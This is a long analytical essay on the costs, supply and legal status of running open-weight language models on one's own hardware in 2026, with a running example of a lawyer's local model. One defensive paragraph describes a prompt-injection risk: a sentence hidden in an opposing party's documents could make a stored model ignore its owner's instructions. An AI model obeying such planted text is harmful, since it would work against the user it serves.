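*A large-memory desktop* makes sense for someone who wants a model between laptop and server size. The $9,500 price in the table is for the cheaper of two M5 Ultra chips, and the better one adds $1,300. A Mac Studio with the M5 Max and 128 gigabytes of memory costs $4,800. Nvidia's alternative is the DGX Spark, a small computer built for AI. Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, reports a new 64-gigabyte version from $4,999. For running a model, this looks like poor value beside a $3,200 Mac Studio with the M5 Max and the same amount of memory, because Nvidia specifies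 only 273 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth for the Spark. The Spark mainly appeals to people who develop software for Nvidia's larger machines.

*A small server* is the first level that can hold a leading open-weight model without severe rounding, and its cost depends on the model. GLM-5.3, with 753 billion parameters, would take about 450 gigabytes if it compresses as well as Muse Spark Open does, so it should barely fit on one 512-gigabyte Mac Studio at $22,299. Muse Spark Open doesn't fit on one of these machines once the computer has set aside working memory. Meta's instructions call for two 512-gigabyte machines or four with 256. The four are cheaper because Apple charges so much for the last 256 gigabytes (Udinmwen, 2026, *Two 256GB M5 Ultra systems cost $701 less than one 512GB model*).

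Kimi K3 is 1.56 terabytes, so it would need four of the 512-gigabyte machines, which would cost about $89,000 in total. Apple says four linked Mac Studios are up to three times as fast as one. It also told reporters that a cluster of four can run from a single wall outlet.

Nvidia sells a more conventional alternative, the DGX Station, with 748 gigabytes of memory in one tower. A shop listed it at nearly $100,000 in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia’s GB300-powered DGX Station desktop tower listed for nearly $100,000 online*. By November the price was about $91,100. Only about a third of the memory is the very fast kind attached to the graphics processor, so a model the size of GLM-5.3 would also need some of the slower memory.

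Higher-end machines can take weeks to arrive. A customer who ordered the 512-gigabyte Mac Studio on 28 October, the day Apple revealed the price, could expect it in late November or early December. That wait is longer than the time Fable 5 was unavailable.

### What a million tokens costs

Hosts usually charge developers by the million tokens. An owner can calculate a comparable figure:

*cost per million tokens = (purchase price ÷ years of use + electricity per year) ÷ millions of tokens per year*

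Hours of use enter the formula indirectly, because they determine how many tokens the computer produces and how much electricity it uses. Any resale value comes off the purchase price.

Take Llama-3.1-8B, an old and small model from Meta. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (2026) gives its hosted price from the company Groq as $0.05 per million tokens of input and $0.08 per million of output. Suppose an owner runs it at 4 bits on the $2,800 Mac Studio. The weights take 4 gigabytes, so the ceiling is about 150 tokens per second, and 100 is a fair guess for real use. Assume also that the computer lasts five years, has no resale value, and draws 200 watts at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. These assumptions give the following costs for output:

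| Time spent generating text | Tokens per year | Owner's cost per million | Owner's cost per year | Same tokens from the host |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes per working day | 22.5 million | $25.00 | $563 | $1.80 |
| 8 hours per working day | 720 million | $0.89 | $640 | $58 |
| Day and night | 3.15 billion | $0.29 | $910 | $252 |

Even running nonstop, the owner's computer costs more than three times as much as the hosted service, and at 15 minutes of use a day it costs about 300 times as much. Electricity alone costs 11 cents per million tokens, while Groq charges 8 cents, so Groq would be cheaper even if the computer were free.

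Owning the hardware compares better when the hosted price is higher. If a host charged $0.60 per million tokens for the lawyer's Qwen model, and the model also ran at 100 tokens per second on her hardware, she would have to generate text for almost nine hours a day, every day of the year, to break even. She actually uses far less than that. At Groq's price for the Llama model, turning a 100,000-token client file into a two-page chronology would cost about half a cent.

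Some published comparisons look much better for owners, usually because they assume the computer is busy. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) uses a version of the same formula and compares the owner's costs with what a host would charge for everything the hardware could produce in eight hours a day, 20 days a month. It also assumes two output tokens for each input token. The lawyer's files involve far more input than output, and hosts charge less for input.

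*Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that running a model on a consumer graphics card costs 40 to 230 times less per token than cheap hosted services. That figure covers electricity but not the card, and it was measured while the card served many requests at once. With the hardware included, an RTX 5090 would take about 24 years to pay for itself at a million tokens per day, but less than ten months for a team using 30 million. The study used January 2026 prices, and graphics cards have become much more expensive since.

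O'Reilly estimated in the spring that a team spending $500 a month on hosted models could recover the cost of a $1,500 computer within a few months. The estimate compares a small local model with an expensive frontier one, so the team saves money only if the small model can do the same work. The $1,500 price is also out of date.

Resale could greatly reduce what the hardware costs its owner. Someone who bought an RTX 5090 at around $2,000 could now sell it for more than that. Today's buyers can't count on this. If new factories bring memory prices down around 2030, a computer bought in 2026 could lose most of its value within the five years in the example.

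### Why shared servers are cheaper

A host can serve the same model for so much less because it serves many customers at once. When one person uses a computer, the processor reads all the active weights from memory to produce a single token. If 50 people are waiting, it can read the weights once and compute a token for each of them. Engineers call this batching. The cost per token keeps falling as the batch grows, until the limit becomes the processor's computing speed or the memory needed for the customers' conversations.

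*Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off between cost and speed for Nvidia's H100, a data-centre processor that rents for about $2 per hour. According to the paper, the host Fireworks sold access to Llama 3 8B in 2024 at about 400 tokens per second for 20 cents per million tokens. If one H100 had served one customer at that speed, a million tokens would have cost $1.39 in rent. Fireworks therefore had to serve at least seven customers at once on each processor to cover the rent at 20 cents. The study estimates that hosts charged less than twice what the processors cost to rent. The low prices therefore seem to come from efficient sharing, and customers needn't assume they are a temporary subsidy.

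*Pay for Hints, Not Answers* ran thousands of queries with a small model on an RTX 5090, a graphics card that individuals can buy, and measured a total of 17,700 tokens per second, far more than one user could get from it. In May 2026 the card rented for $0.37 per hour, so a million tokens cost about half a cent. The card's retail price of $6,599 would cover two years of continuous rental at that rate.

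Renting a processor doesn't save money over using a hosted model if the processor mostly serves one request at a time. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) priced an older Nvidia processor, the A100, rented from Microsoft around the clock at $2,241 a month. Its measured output was about 288 million tokens a month, or $7.78 per million. To match hosted prices of $0.15 to $0.60 per million, it would have had to produce 3.7 to 14.9 billion tokens a month. For people who need a model only a few hours a month, it is cheaper to rent by the hour and switch the machine off after use.

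Hosts also keep their machines busier by serving many customers. At 15 minutes per working day, the lawyer's computer would generate text for 0.7% of the year. Large cloud companies also have an advantage in buying memory, because they sign contracts years ahead while makers of ordinary computers have to pay the current price.

Small groups of people benefit less from sharing than these figures suggest, particularly with a mixture of experts. The lawyer's model uses 8 of its 256 groups of weights for each token. If 12 people each need a token at the same moment, and the choices are random, their tokens will use about 80 different groups. The processor then has to read about ten times as many of those weights as it would for one person, which slows everyone's answers. A large host has enough customers to use every group many times over. A mixture of experts therefore suits a single owner or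 a very large host better than a club of a dozen.

An organization that wants to run the largest open-weight models for many employees needs a data-centre machine. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the cost of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 processors at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance. That is about $23 per hour, whether or not anyone is using it. According to the study, hosted models may remain preferable for organizations with light or irregular use. The price may also rise after the buyer has agreed to it. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, describes manufacturers raising prices months after customers signed contracts.

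### Electricity, set-up and upkeep

Electricity is a minor expense for a backup. O'Reilly puts it at $20 to $40 a month for a computer with a consumer graphics card. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that would run an RTX 5090 at its full 575 watts for six to twelve hours a day. The lawyer's 15 minutes on a 200-watt desktop would cost about $2.50 a year, plus a little for leaving the machine on. Electricity matters more in a cluster, since even one 2025 Mac Studio is rated for up to 480 watts, according to YugaTech's *Apple Mac Studio (2025)*.

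Her own time could cost more than the computer. Suppose she spends five hours choosing, installing and testing the model, then an hour every three months updating it and testing it on a real client file. Over five years that comes to 25 hours. If she could otherwise bill that time at $150 an hour, it costs her $3,750, compared with $2,800 for the Mac Studio. A hobbyist who enjoys the work would count the time as free, or even as a benefit.

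Upkeep costs rise quickly when other people depend on the machine. O'Reilly says organizations may need guaranteed availability, shared access and compliance records, and puts the cost of a dedicated engineer at $200,000 a year. Few small organizations would hire one for a backup, but even a tenth of an engineer's time would cost $20,000 a year. That is more than twice the yearly cost of the two Mac Studios that can hold Muse Spark Open, if the computers last five years.

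## Whether new open-weight models will keep being released

Premise 4 requires a local model to stay useful and lawful. Its usefulness depends partly on companies its owner can't influence. The lawyer's copy of Qwen4-35B-A3B will keep running whatever Alibaba does. But the best laptop models trail the best hosted ones by only five to ten months because developers keep publishing better small models. If they stopped, her coverage gap would grow every month.

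### How a stored model ages

Model weights don't wear out, although the world around them changes. The disk they are stored on can fail, so a careful owner keeps a second copy.

A model stops learning when its developer finishes training it. The lawyer's copy contains no court rulings or procedural changes from after Alibaba collected the training text, so it may state an outdated rule as if it were current. This hardly matters for a chronology, because the facts are all in the client's file, but for a letter explaining a client's options, she would have to paste in the current rule herself.

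New software may not open old model files. In August 2023 the programmers who maintain llama.cpp replaced its file format, GGML, with GGUF, and new versions of the program stopped opening GGML files. People who had kept the old program could still use their files, and the rest had to convert them or download new ones. GGUF lets programmers add information without breaking existing files, so another such break is less likely. Still, an owner who wants a model to last should save the program's installer with the weights, and keep the developer's original file as well as the compressed copy, because later tools are more likely to accept the original. New software can also improve an old model, for instance by making it answer faster on the same computer.

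A stored model also keeps its weaknesses. Someone might discover that a certain sentence, hidden in a document, makes the model ignore its owner's instructions. A company that hosts the model can retrain it or filter out the sentence for every customer at once. The lawyer's copy stays vulnerable until she replaces it, and much of the material she gives it comes from the other side in a dispute, who could hide the sentence there.

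An owner can manage all of this for a few years, but the local model will fall further behind hosted ones unless developers release new open-weight models.

### Why companies publish weights, and why they might stop

James Betker's *Open Weight Durability* (2026) argues that the supply of new open-weight models may not last. Betker, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI, likes these models and hopes to run a private assistant on a computer in his basement. But he is almost certain that no company now earns back what it spends on the models it gives away. He attributes the releases to overinvestment in AI, the lead that OpenAI and Anthropic have over everyone else, the prestige of publishing, and lax regulation, any of which could change. He doesn't believe a Chinese laboratory that overtook Claude and GPT would publish its weights.

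He also thinks one traditional reason for releasing models has weakened. A company that released a model used to get free engineering, because outside programmers wrote tools for running and adapting it. Most models, including closed ones, now work with the same tools, so a company can benefit from that work without releasing anything.

Once a company has trained a model, uploading the file costs almost nothing, but the company gives up revenue because other hosts can sell the same model more cheaply. Companies should therefore become less willing to publish as hosted sales become more valuable, as Betker predicts. Publishing a small model gives up little revenue, because hosts charge cents per million tokens and few customers would pay much more.

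Small models are also fairly cheap to train. Researchers commonly estimate the computing needed as follows:

*training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Alibaba reported training its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. Training a model with 4 billion active parameters on that much text would take about 9 × 10^23 operations. Renting Nvidia H100s for this at $2 per hour each, running at 40% of their top speed, would cost roughly $1.2 million. Staff, data, failed experiments and later stages of training can multiply that figure several times, and small models often learn from the answers of a much larger one, which also costs money. Even so, a university consortium or a government could afford it. Betker's argument is much stronger for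 the largest models.

Betker proposes two motives that might last. Nvidia sells the processors that run open-weight models, so it benefits when more of these models are released. Thinking Machines, the startup behind Inkling, publishes a model and charges customers to train it further on their own data, though he isn't sure this can make a profit.

Z.ai had a more immediate commercial reason. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) reports that Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek published R1 and became famous. It quotes Li Zixuan, who directs Z.ai's product strategy, as saying that a Chinese company also has to release its weights to enter the American market, because customers there "just don't accept your API" (its hosted service). This reason should last as long as American customers distrust Chinese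 companies' hosted services. It also gives a company good reason to publish even if it has caught up with its rivals, which Betker's account doesn't allow for.

### Why Beijing has encouraged open releases

China's government has its own reasons for supporting open-weight releases, which partly answer Betker. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption. By then, developers had published over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face.

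Cheung and Wang trace the policy to China's shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China has only 5% as much as America. When Chinese companies publish their models, developers around the world improve them, and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their processors to the published weights, which helps them compete with Nvidia. Another motive is influence over technical standards. In what the legal scholar Zhang Huibin calls "using technology to carry rules", he argues that countries that accept Chinese models as a public good will naturally accept the standards that come with them.

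Security officials also have a reason to like open weights. A bank or an army that has the weights can run the model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access. Chinese scholars point out that even a domestic company could cut off access to a closed model.

These motives are more durable than prestige, but several depend on China being behind. If its companies had enough processors to serve customers worldwide themselves, they would need the free help less. The standards motive, by contrast, grows stronger as more countries adopt the models. Meinhardt and colleagues call the long-term prospects of open-weight business strategies uncertain and see "no guarantee" that state support will continue.

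In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) warns against concluding that China has committed itself to open weights, as some observers did after President Xi Jinping called for "open source and openness" in July. Xi's next point in that speech was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster thinks the government wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them. It could certainly stop the releases, so he infers from the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider them an unacceptable risk.

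He doubts that fear of dissidents would change their minds, because Chinese platforms already verify and monitor their users, and the best models need very expensive hardware. He thinks a model that is good enough at hacking would be more likely to change them. Some scholars want to act sooner. Cheung and Wang describe a proposal by Huang Li to ban publishing any model whose weights could help people find flaws in computer systems. That ban might already cover GLM-5.3, which turned Firefox fixes into working attacks.

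### What developers did in 2026

The record for 2026 partly fits Betker's theory. Alibaba is the clearest example. Cheung and Wang report that its technical team, which wanted to release weights in full, disagreed in January with management, which cared more about revenue from hosted access. The dispute may have contributed to the departure of the cloud division's chief technology officer. Alibaba kept Qwen 3 Max closed and later did the same with Qwen4-Max, but it still publishes small models such as the lawyer's. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its Doubao models closed.

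As a compromise, Moonshot published Kimi K3, its largest model, under a licence that requires big hosting companies to negotiate before they sell access. This recovers some of the revenue that Moonshot loses by publishing, and it costs private users nothing. Z.ai's delay in publishing GLM-5.4 has a similar effect, because customers who want the newest model have to use the hosted version in the meantime.

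Meta has changed its position on open weights more than once. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, defended publishing the Llama models by arguing that Meta, unlike its rivals, didn't make its money by selling access to AI. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Betker thinks Meta promoted open weights when it was behind and stopped when it seemed to be ahead. In 2026 it released the weights of Muse Glimmer and the much larger Muse Spark Open. Betker doubts that Meta's new AI laboratory had always intended to release weights, though he allows that it might have. Meta's example suggests that a company that stops releasing open-weight models may start again when its circumstances change.

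Amazon released Ergo, another large American model, in early December. But the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that American releases are voluntary and occasional, so developers can't plan around them. The leading companies don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a better one.

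AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. The Manhattan Institute paper proposes giving it to them if they promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent evaluators have checked each one for risks. A predictable schedule would be more useful to someone relying on a local model than a single impressive release. But the plan depends on how badly the companies want the protection, and a company that earns billions from hosted models might prefer to do without it.

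The trend looks fairly reassuring for home users. Developers have become more protective of their largest models but continue to publish small ones under permissive licences. They can still use a closed flagship model to train an open one that runs on a laptop, because they have the flagship's weights. An organization that has spent $45,000 on a pair of Mac Studios to run large models has more reason to worry about whether new ones will be released.

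### China's Announcement No. 48

Chinese laboratories publish most of the leading open-weight models, so a single government could interrupt much of the supply. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes talks between China's commerce ministry and companies including Alibaba and Z.ai about limiting foreign users' downloads of model weights while still letting them use hosted services. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* says Chinese open models are unlikely to disappear, but advises against assuming that every future release will be available.

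On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026), which contains a draft and a rule. Only the rule took effect.

The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The ministries invited comments until 15 November. Meanwhile, anyone exporting a technology on the proposed list has to register first. This applies to companies that sell a technology abroad, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control, and it covers exports already under way. The exporter has to tell the ministry who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at what price, which is easier to do for a contract with one customer than for a file that anyone can download.

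The registration rule requires companies to file information but not to wait for permission, and companies decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list.

Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports how Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, explained the draft's limits for large models. The draft covers a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, it has more than 2 trillion parameters, or its abilities rank in the global top ten. Models of any size would need a licence if they were trained on what Chinese law calls "important data", and the ministries would ban the export of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive kind.

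The first limit, 10^26 operations, is very high. By the earlier estimate, reaching it would cost about $140 million in rented H100s. Moonshot reported training the original Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens. That takes about 3 × 10^24 operations, or 3% of the limit. The other two limits are easier to reach. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and AKE Group's *China* (2026) reports that independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several combined tests. The lawyer's model is far below all three limits.

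A ministry spokesperson explained the treatment of different kinds of export in answers published by the news agency Xinhua. For a model that needs a licence but isn't banned, they amount to this:

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Leaves weights online that it has already published | No control |
| Sells hosted access to foreigners | No control |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | No control |
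| Publishes the weights of a new model | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |

China would thus control the transfer of weights but leave hosted use unrestricted. The US order against Fable 5, by contrast, treated hosted use as an export. Chinese officials have good reason to focus on weights, since a company can cut off a customer who uses its hosted model but can't take back weights it has handed over.

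### Whether approval will really be automatic

The ministry said that companies publishing AI technology could export "basically" as soon as they filed. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) cites Chinese analysts who expect no obstacle to international exchange. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also suggests that the rules could let DeepSeek and Alibaba continue expanding abroad. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke is more pessimistic. She argues that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the supply, even though it isn't doing so.

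Under an automatic licence, a company that can now simply upload its weights would first have to apply to officials. The government could later stop a particular release by slowing approval or ending the automatic treatment, without writing a new law. But Beijing can already stop a release with a phone call, and published limits may reassure developers whose models fall below them. The draft is also much milder than the download restrictions that officials discussed with companies earlier in the year.

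The first test came within a week, on 22 October, when Yuyuan Tantian announced that DeepSeek and another Chinese company, MiniMax, had been through the new process. English reports described this as a clearance, and Stan quotes a translation in which the two companies "obtained" rights to publish and to license abroad. The Chinese wording in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) is closer to "completed registration and then went ahead". That fits the temporary rule, which requires no official approval. The announcement shows that registration didn't block two prominent companies, but it is poor evidence of how officials will handle licences. Neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about the announcement.

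Comments closed on 15 November. In early December there was still no sign of a final catalogue, which would leave the registration rule in force. Alibaba released the lawyer's model during this period. The company's closed flagship, Qwen4-Max, has 2.4 trillion parameters, so the draft would have covered it if Alibaba had published it. There is no evidence that the draft influenced Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed, and the company had commercial reasons to do so anyway.

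The draft excludes technology that is already public, so it would not affect copies that users have saved. Kimi K3 would exceed the size limit, but it would be exempt because Moonshot published it in July. The draft could still reduce the future supply of very large Chinese models.

### American control before release

In June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asked for a voluntary scheme under which companies show the government new models before release. By mid-October, the administration still hadn't published the framework for carrying it out. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...* (Conner, 2026) lists questions that outsiders therefore couldn't answer, including which models the framework covers and who has access to the document. Conner calls the scheme a "de facto" licensing system, meaning that it works as licensing in practice,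 whatever its legal form. OpenAI waited for the Commerce Department's approval before launching GPT-5.6, which supports his view.

A 30-day review would hardly affect someone who wants a backup, since it would add only a month to a lag of five to ten months. A refusal would be much more serious, and officials have a stronger reason to refuse an open-weight release than a hosted one. The government was able to have Fable 5 withdrawn three days after its launch. It couldn't have done that if thousands of people had already downloaded the weights, so officials who have doubts about an open-weight model have to act before it is published.

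The government's legal power to do so is uncertain. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule did not cover published weights, and the Trump administration withdrew it two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang conclude that the government has no legal tool for controlling weights. That may be too strong, because the Commerce Department stretched its existing powers to cover a hosted model in the June letter to Anthropic. It could send a similar letter to a developer that was about to publish a model's weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of weights once they publish them.

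A developer could also object on constitutional grounds. American courts seldom let the government require permission before someone speaks, and in the 1990s programmers used this principle to challenge export controls on encryption software. In 2000 a federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. That protection may not extend to model weights, because programmers write source code for other people to read and nobody can read a file of weights. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections either way.

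Congress could partly determine whether new open-weight models keep being released. Kimi K3 reopened a debate in Washington about restricting them, and by late 2026 several bills on advanced AI were circulating, including the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

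Two provisions in any such law would most affect the supply of new open-weight models. The first is a duty to test a model before release. A company that already tests its hosted models could comply at little extra cost, but a university or small startup might not be able to. The effect would depend largely on whether the duty applied only above a certain size, as in the Chinese draft.

The second is liability for modified copies. Suppose someone removes a model's safety training and uses the result to defraud people. If the original developer has to pay, it faces a risk that grows with every download and that it can't end by withdrawing the model. Its safest course would be to stop publishing models. If only the person who modified the model is liable, the developer's incentives barely change, but victims may go uncompensated because that person has no money or can't be identified. A law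 could also divide responsibility, for instance by making developers liable only for misuse that reasonable testing would have revealed, which would give them a reason to test.

### What European law requires

The European Union regulates open-weight models more explicitly. Under its AI Act, developers of general-purpose models have had to document their work since August 2025. The act excuses them from much of this if they publish the weights under a free and open licence, but they must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a licence that restricts commercial use or requires large users to pay doesn't qualify. Apache 2.0 qualifies, but Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't.

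The exemption doesn't cover models that pose what the act calls systemic risk. The act presumes this risk for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of China's proposed limit. Developers of these models have to assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft, even if they give the weights away. A model like the lawyer's, trained with around 10^24 operations or less, is well below this threshold.

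Someone who only downloads a model has none of these duties. Someone who modifies one can become its legal provider, but under the guidelines this normally happens only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. For a model like the lawyer's, that would mean renting about $400,000 worth of processors, so she won't reach the threshold by fine-tuning it on her old chronologies.

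European users face a more practical danger, that a developer will exclude them. In 2024 Meta complained of unpredictable European regulation and refused to license its Llama models that could process images to people and companies based in the EU. The weights were still easy to find online, but a European law firm could not lawfully install them. EU users therefore have another reason to prefer developers that use standard licences, which don't distinguish between countries.

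### If the releases stopped

A complete stop in releases is unlikely, since American, Chinese and European developers would all have to stop wanting to release models, or stop being allowed to, at about the same time. A local model ten months behind the frontier trails by about 12 points on Epoch AI's index. If releases stopped and hosted models kept improving at their recent pace, the gap would grow to 26 points after one year and 40 after two. That would hurt a freelance programmer competing for work much more than it would hurt the lawyer.

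Users could slow the decline by training existing models further. The many modified versions of Qwen show that plenty of people know how to do this. They can add recent knowledge or improve a model at one kind of work, but fine-tuning probably can't keep a small model as capable as hosted models that developers train from scratch with far more computing power.

Owners could also switch to larger models that developers have already published. Kimi K3.1 Pro is far stronger than anything that fits on a good personal computer, and the main obstacle to running it at home is the price of memory. If new factories make memory cheap after 2030, someone who saved its weights could get a much better local model without any new release. The weights would fit on an ordinary two-terabyte disk, since Kimi K3, which has the same number of parameters, takes up 1.56 terabytes.

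## Whether governments can reach copies already downloaded

Premise 4 also requires a local model to stay lawful. The Apache licence stops Alibaba from withdrawing the lawyer's permission to use her copy, but a government could still forbid her to use it. In early December 2026, private individuals in the United States could lawfully keep and run open-weight models. If that changed, the effect on the lawyer would depend on which stage the government restricted, from Alibaba's release of the model to its use on her laptop.

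### From the download site to the owner's disk

| Where a state can act | What it can do | How enforceable it is | A copy already saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download site | Order the site to remove a model | Easy for the official page, hard for unofficial copies | Keeps working |
| Cloud host | Forbid hosting, or make hosts liable for harm | Easy against companies that advertise the model | Keeps working if the owner has a machine |
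| App store | Have apps that run models removed | Easy on phones, nearly useless on desktops | Keeps working without app updates |
| Business user | Forbid, license or audit use | Good, if the firm knows what it is running | Runs, but may be unlawful to use |
| Professions and public contracts | Make a licence or contract depend on not using it | Good | Runs, but using it could cost the owner their living |
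| Hardware seller | Restrict sales of powerful machines | Feasible for servers, hardly for laptops | Keeps working until the machine fails |
| Private owner | Make possession a crime | Poor, apart from chance discoveries | Runs, but the owner risks prosecution |

Hugging Face is an American company, so a court could order it to take down a model, and the official page might be gone within hours. Unofficial copies are much harder to remove. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. Within about two weeks someone had shared them over BitTorrent, which lets users' computers pass pieces of a file directly to each other. Meta sent takedown notices, but people who wanted the file could still find it.

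A model downloaded from a stranger may have been altered. The lawyer can guard against this by saving the checksum that Hugging Face displays for each file. A checksum is a short code that anyone can compute from a file, and it changes if the file does. If her copy is damaged, she can use the saved checksums to check that a replacement from an unofficial source is identical.

Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, its chief executive announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026). More than 18 million people use the site, which holds over 3 million models. Huang promised that it would stay open to models from every developer and would not require Nvidia's hardware. The Justice Department is examining whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).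 The companies hadn't completed the deal by 4 December, and *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the first half of 2027 as their target.

Nvidia has a good commercial reason to keep Huang's promise, because open-weight models help it sell processors. But it needs the Commerce Department's permission to sell many of those processors abroad, so officials who wanted a model removed would have more influence over Hugging Face than they have now. Alibaba runs a similar site, ModelScope, which is subject to Chinese law. Anyone who depends on a model should keep their own copy, whoever owns the sites.

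Cloud hosts are the easiest target because there are only a few large ones and they have a lot to lose. According to the legal website Lawfare, the Trump administration was reportedly considering an order in September that would make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Liability could work almost as well as a ban, since few hosts would accept an open-ended legal risk for a product they sell for cents per million tokens. The government would find it harder to stop someone who rents a bare machine and copies the weights onto it, because the cloud company may not know which model is running.

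Removing an app from the stores also affects new users more than existing ones. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had DeepSeek's app withdrawn from the country's app stores for about two months. People who had already installed it could keep using it, and anyone could still download DeepSeek's weights. Desktop users don't need an app store, because they can install programs such as llama.cpp directly from the internet.

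Businesses generally obey such rules because they have auditors, insurers and employees who might report them. But they may not know which models they are using. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. An American company can sell a document-search program without telling its customers that the program runs on Qwen.

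Rules for professions need even less policing. If the lawyer's bar association forbade a model, she would stop using it for client work, because her licence to practise is worth far more to her than the model.

Governments already restrict sales of AI hardware, though mainly to control who gets large amounts of it abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an American rule in force since 19 November. It requires licences for sending advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, and for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. A similar rule for home computers would be much harder to write, because the Mac mini that holds the lawyer's model is the same machine a video editor buys.

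Private owners are the hardest to reach. A model on an offline computer sends out nothing anyone could detect, and the police normally need a warrant to search a house. But the download site and the internet provider may have records of who downloaded the file, and American customs officers can generally search a traveller's laptop without a warrant. A determined government could prosecute some owners as a warning to the rest, but it would not find most copies.

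### Whether a ban would work

Several writers conclude that banning a published model is futile because nobody can recall released weights, a fact Özcan and colleagues also stress. The AI reporter Tony Peng adds that people share weights around the world within minutes, so an American ban "would only stop legitimate American companies and researchers", while bad actors abroad would still download the file.

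Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, disagrees with Peng. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026), published by Tech Policy Press, he quotes Peng and compares Peng's argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns and copyright infringement anyway, and he thinks gun bans have greatly improved public safety. He says people who wanted an outlawed model would have to get it from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on the servers of a company like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which American law can reach. A ban would push the model underground, where ordinary companies would no longer want it.

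MacCarthy wants to outlaw only those open-weight models that have failed a safety review, and he calls a general ban a "terrible idea". No such review exists yet for open-weight models, because the administration's voluntary scheme apparently leaves them out.

His account of how people would get a banned model is roughly right for the largest models. Kimi K3 needs about $89,000 worth of Mac Studios, so nearly everyone who uses it depends on a host. He is wrong about small models. The lawyer's model fits on a USB stick and runs on a computer she already owns, and she could copy it for a friend in a few minutes. A ban would therefore work best on the largest models, which are the most likely to be dangerous when they first appear, but it would become less effective as developers learned to get the same abilities into smaller files.

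Peng and MacCarthy disagree less about the facts than they seem to. Peng complains that a ban would stop legitimate companies from using a model, which is most of what MacCarthy expects a ban to achieve. They differ over whether a ban is worth imposing if a criminal in another country keeps his copy. That depends on the danger, because stopping legitimate users solves most of the problem if American hospitals are running a model with a hidden flaw, but very little of it if a terrorist wants to use the model to make a virus. MacCarthy acknowledges that users outside American jurisdiction are hard to reach and hopes that China will cooperate against the most dangerous models.

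American law shut down a company that sold DVD-copying software but left private copies of such software alone. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. Three years later, after losing in court, an American company called 321 Studios stopped selling its popular DVD copier and closed. Anyone can still download free software to copy DVDs at home.

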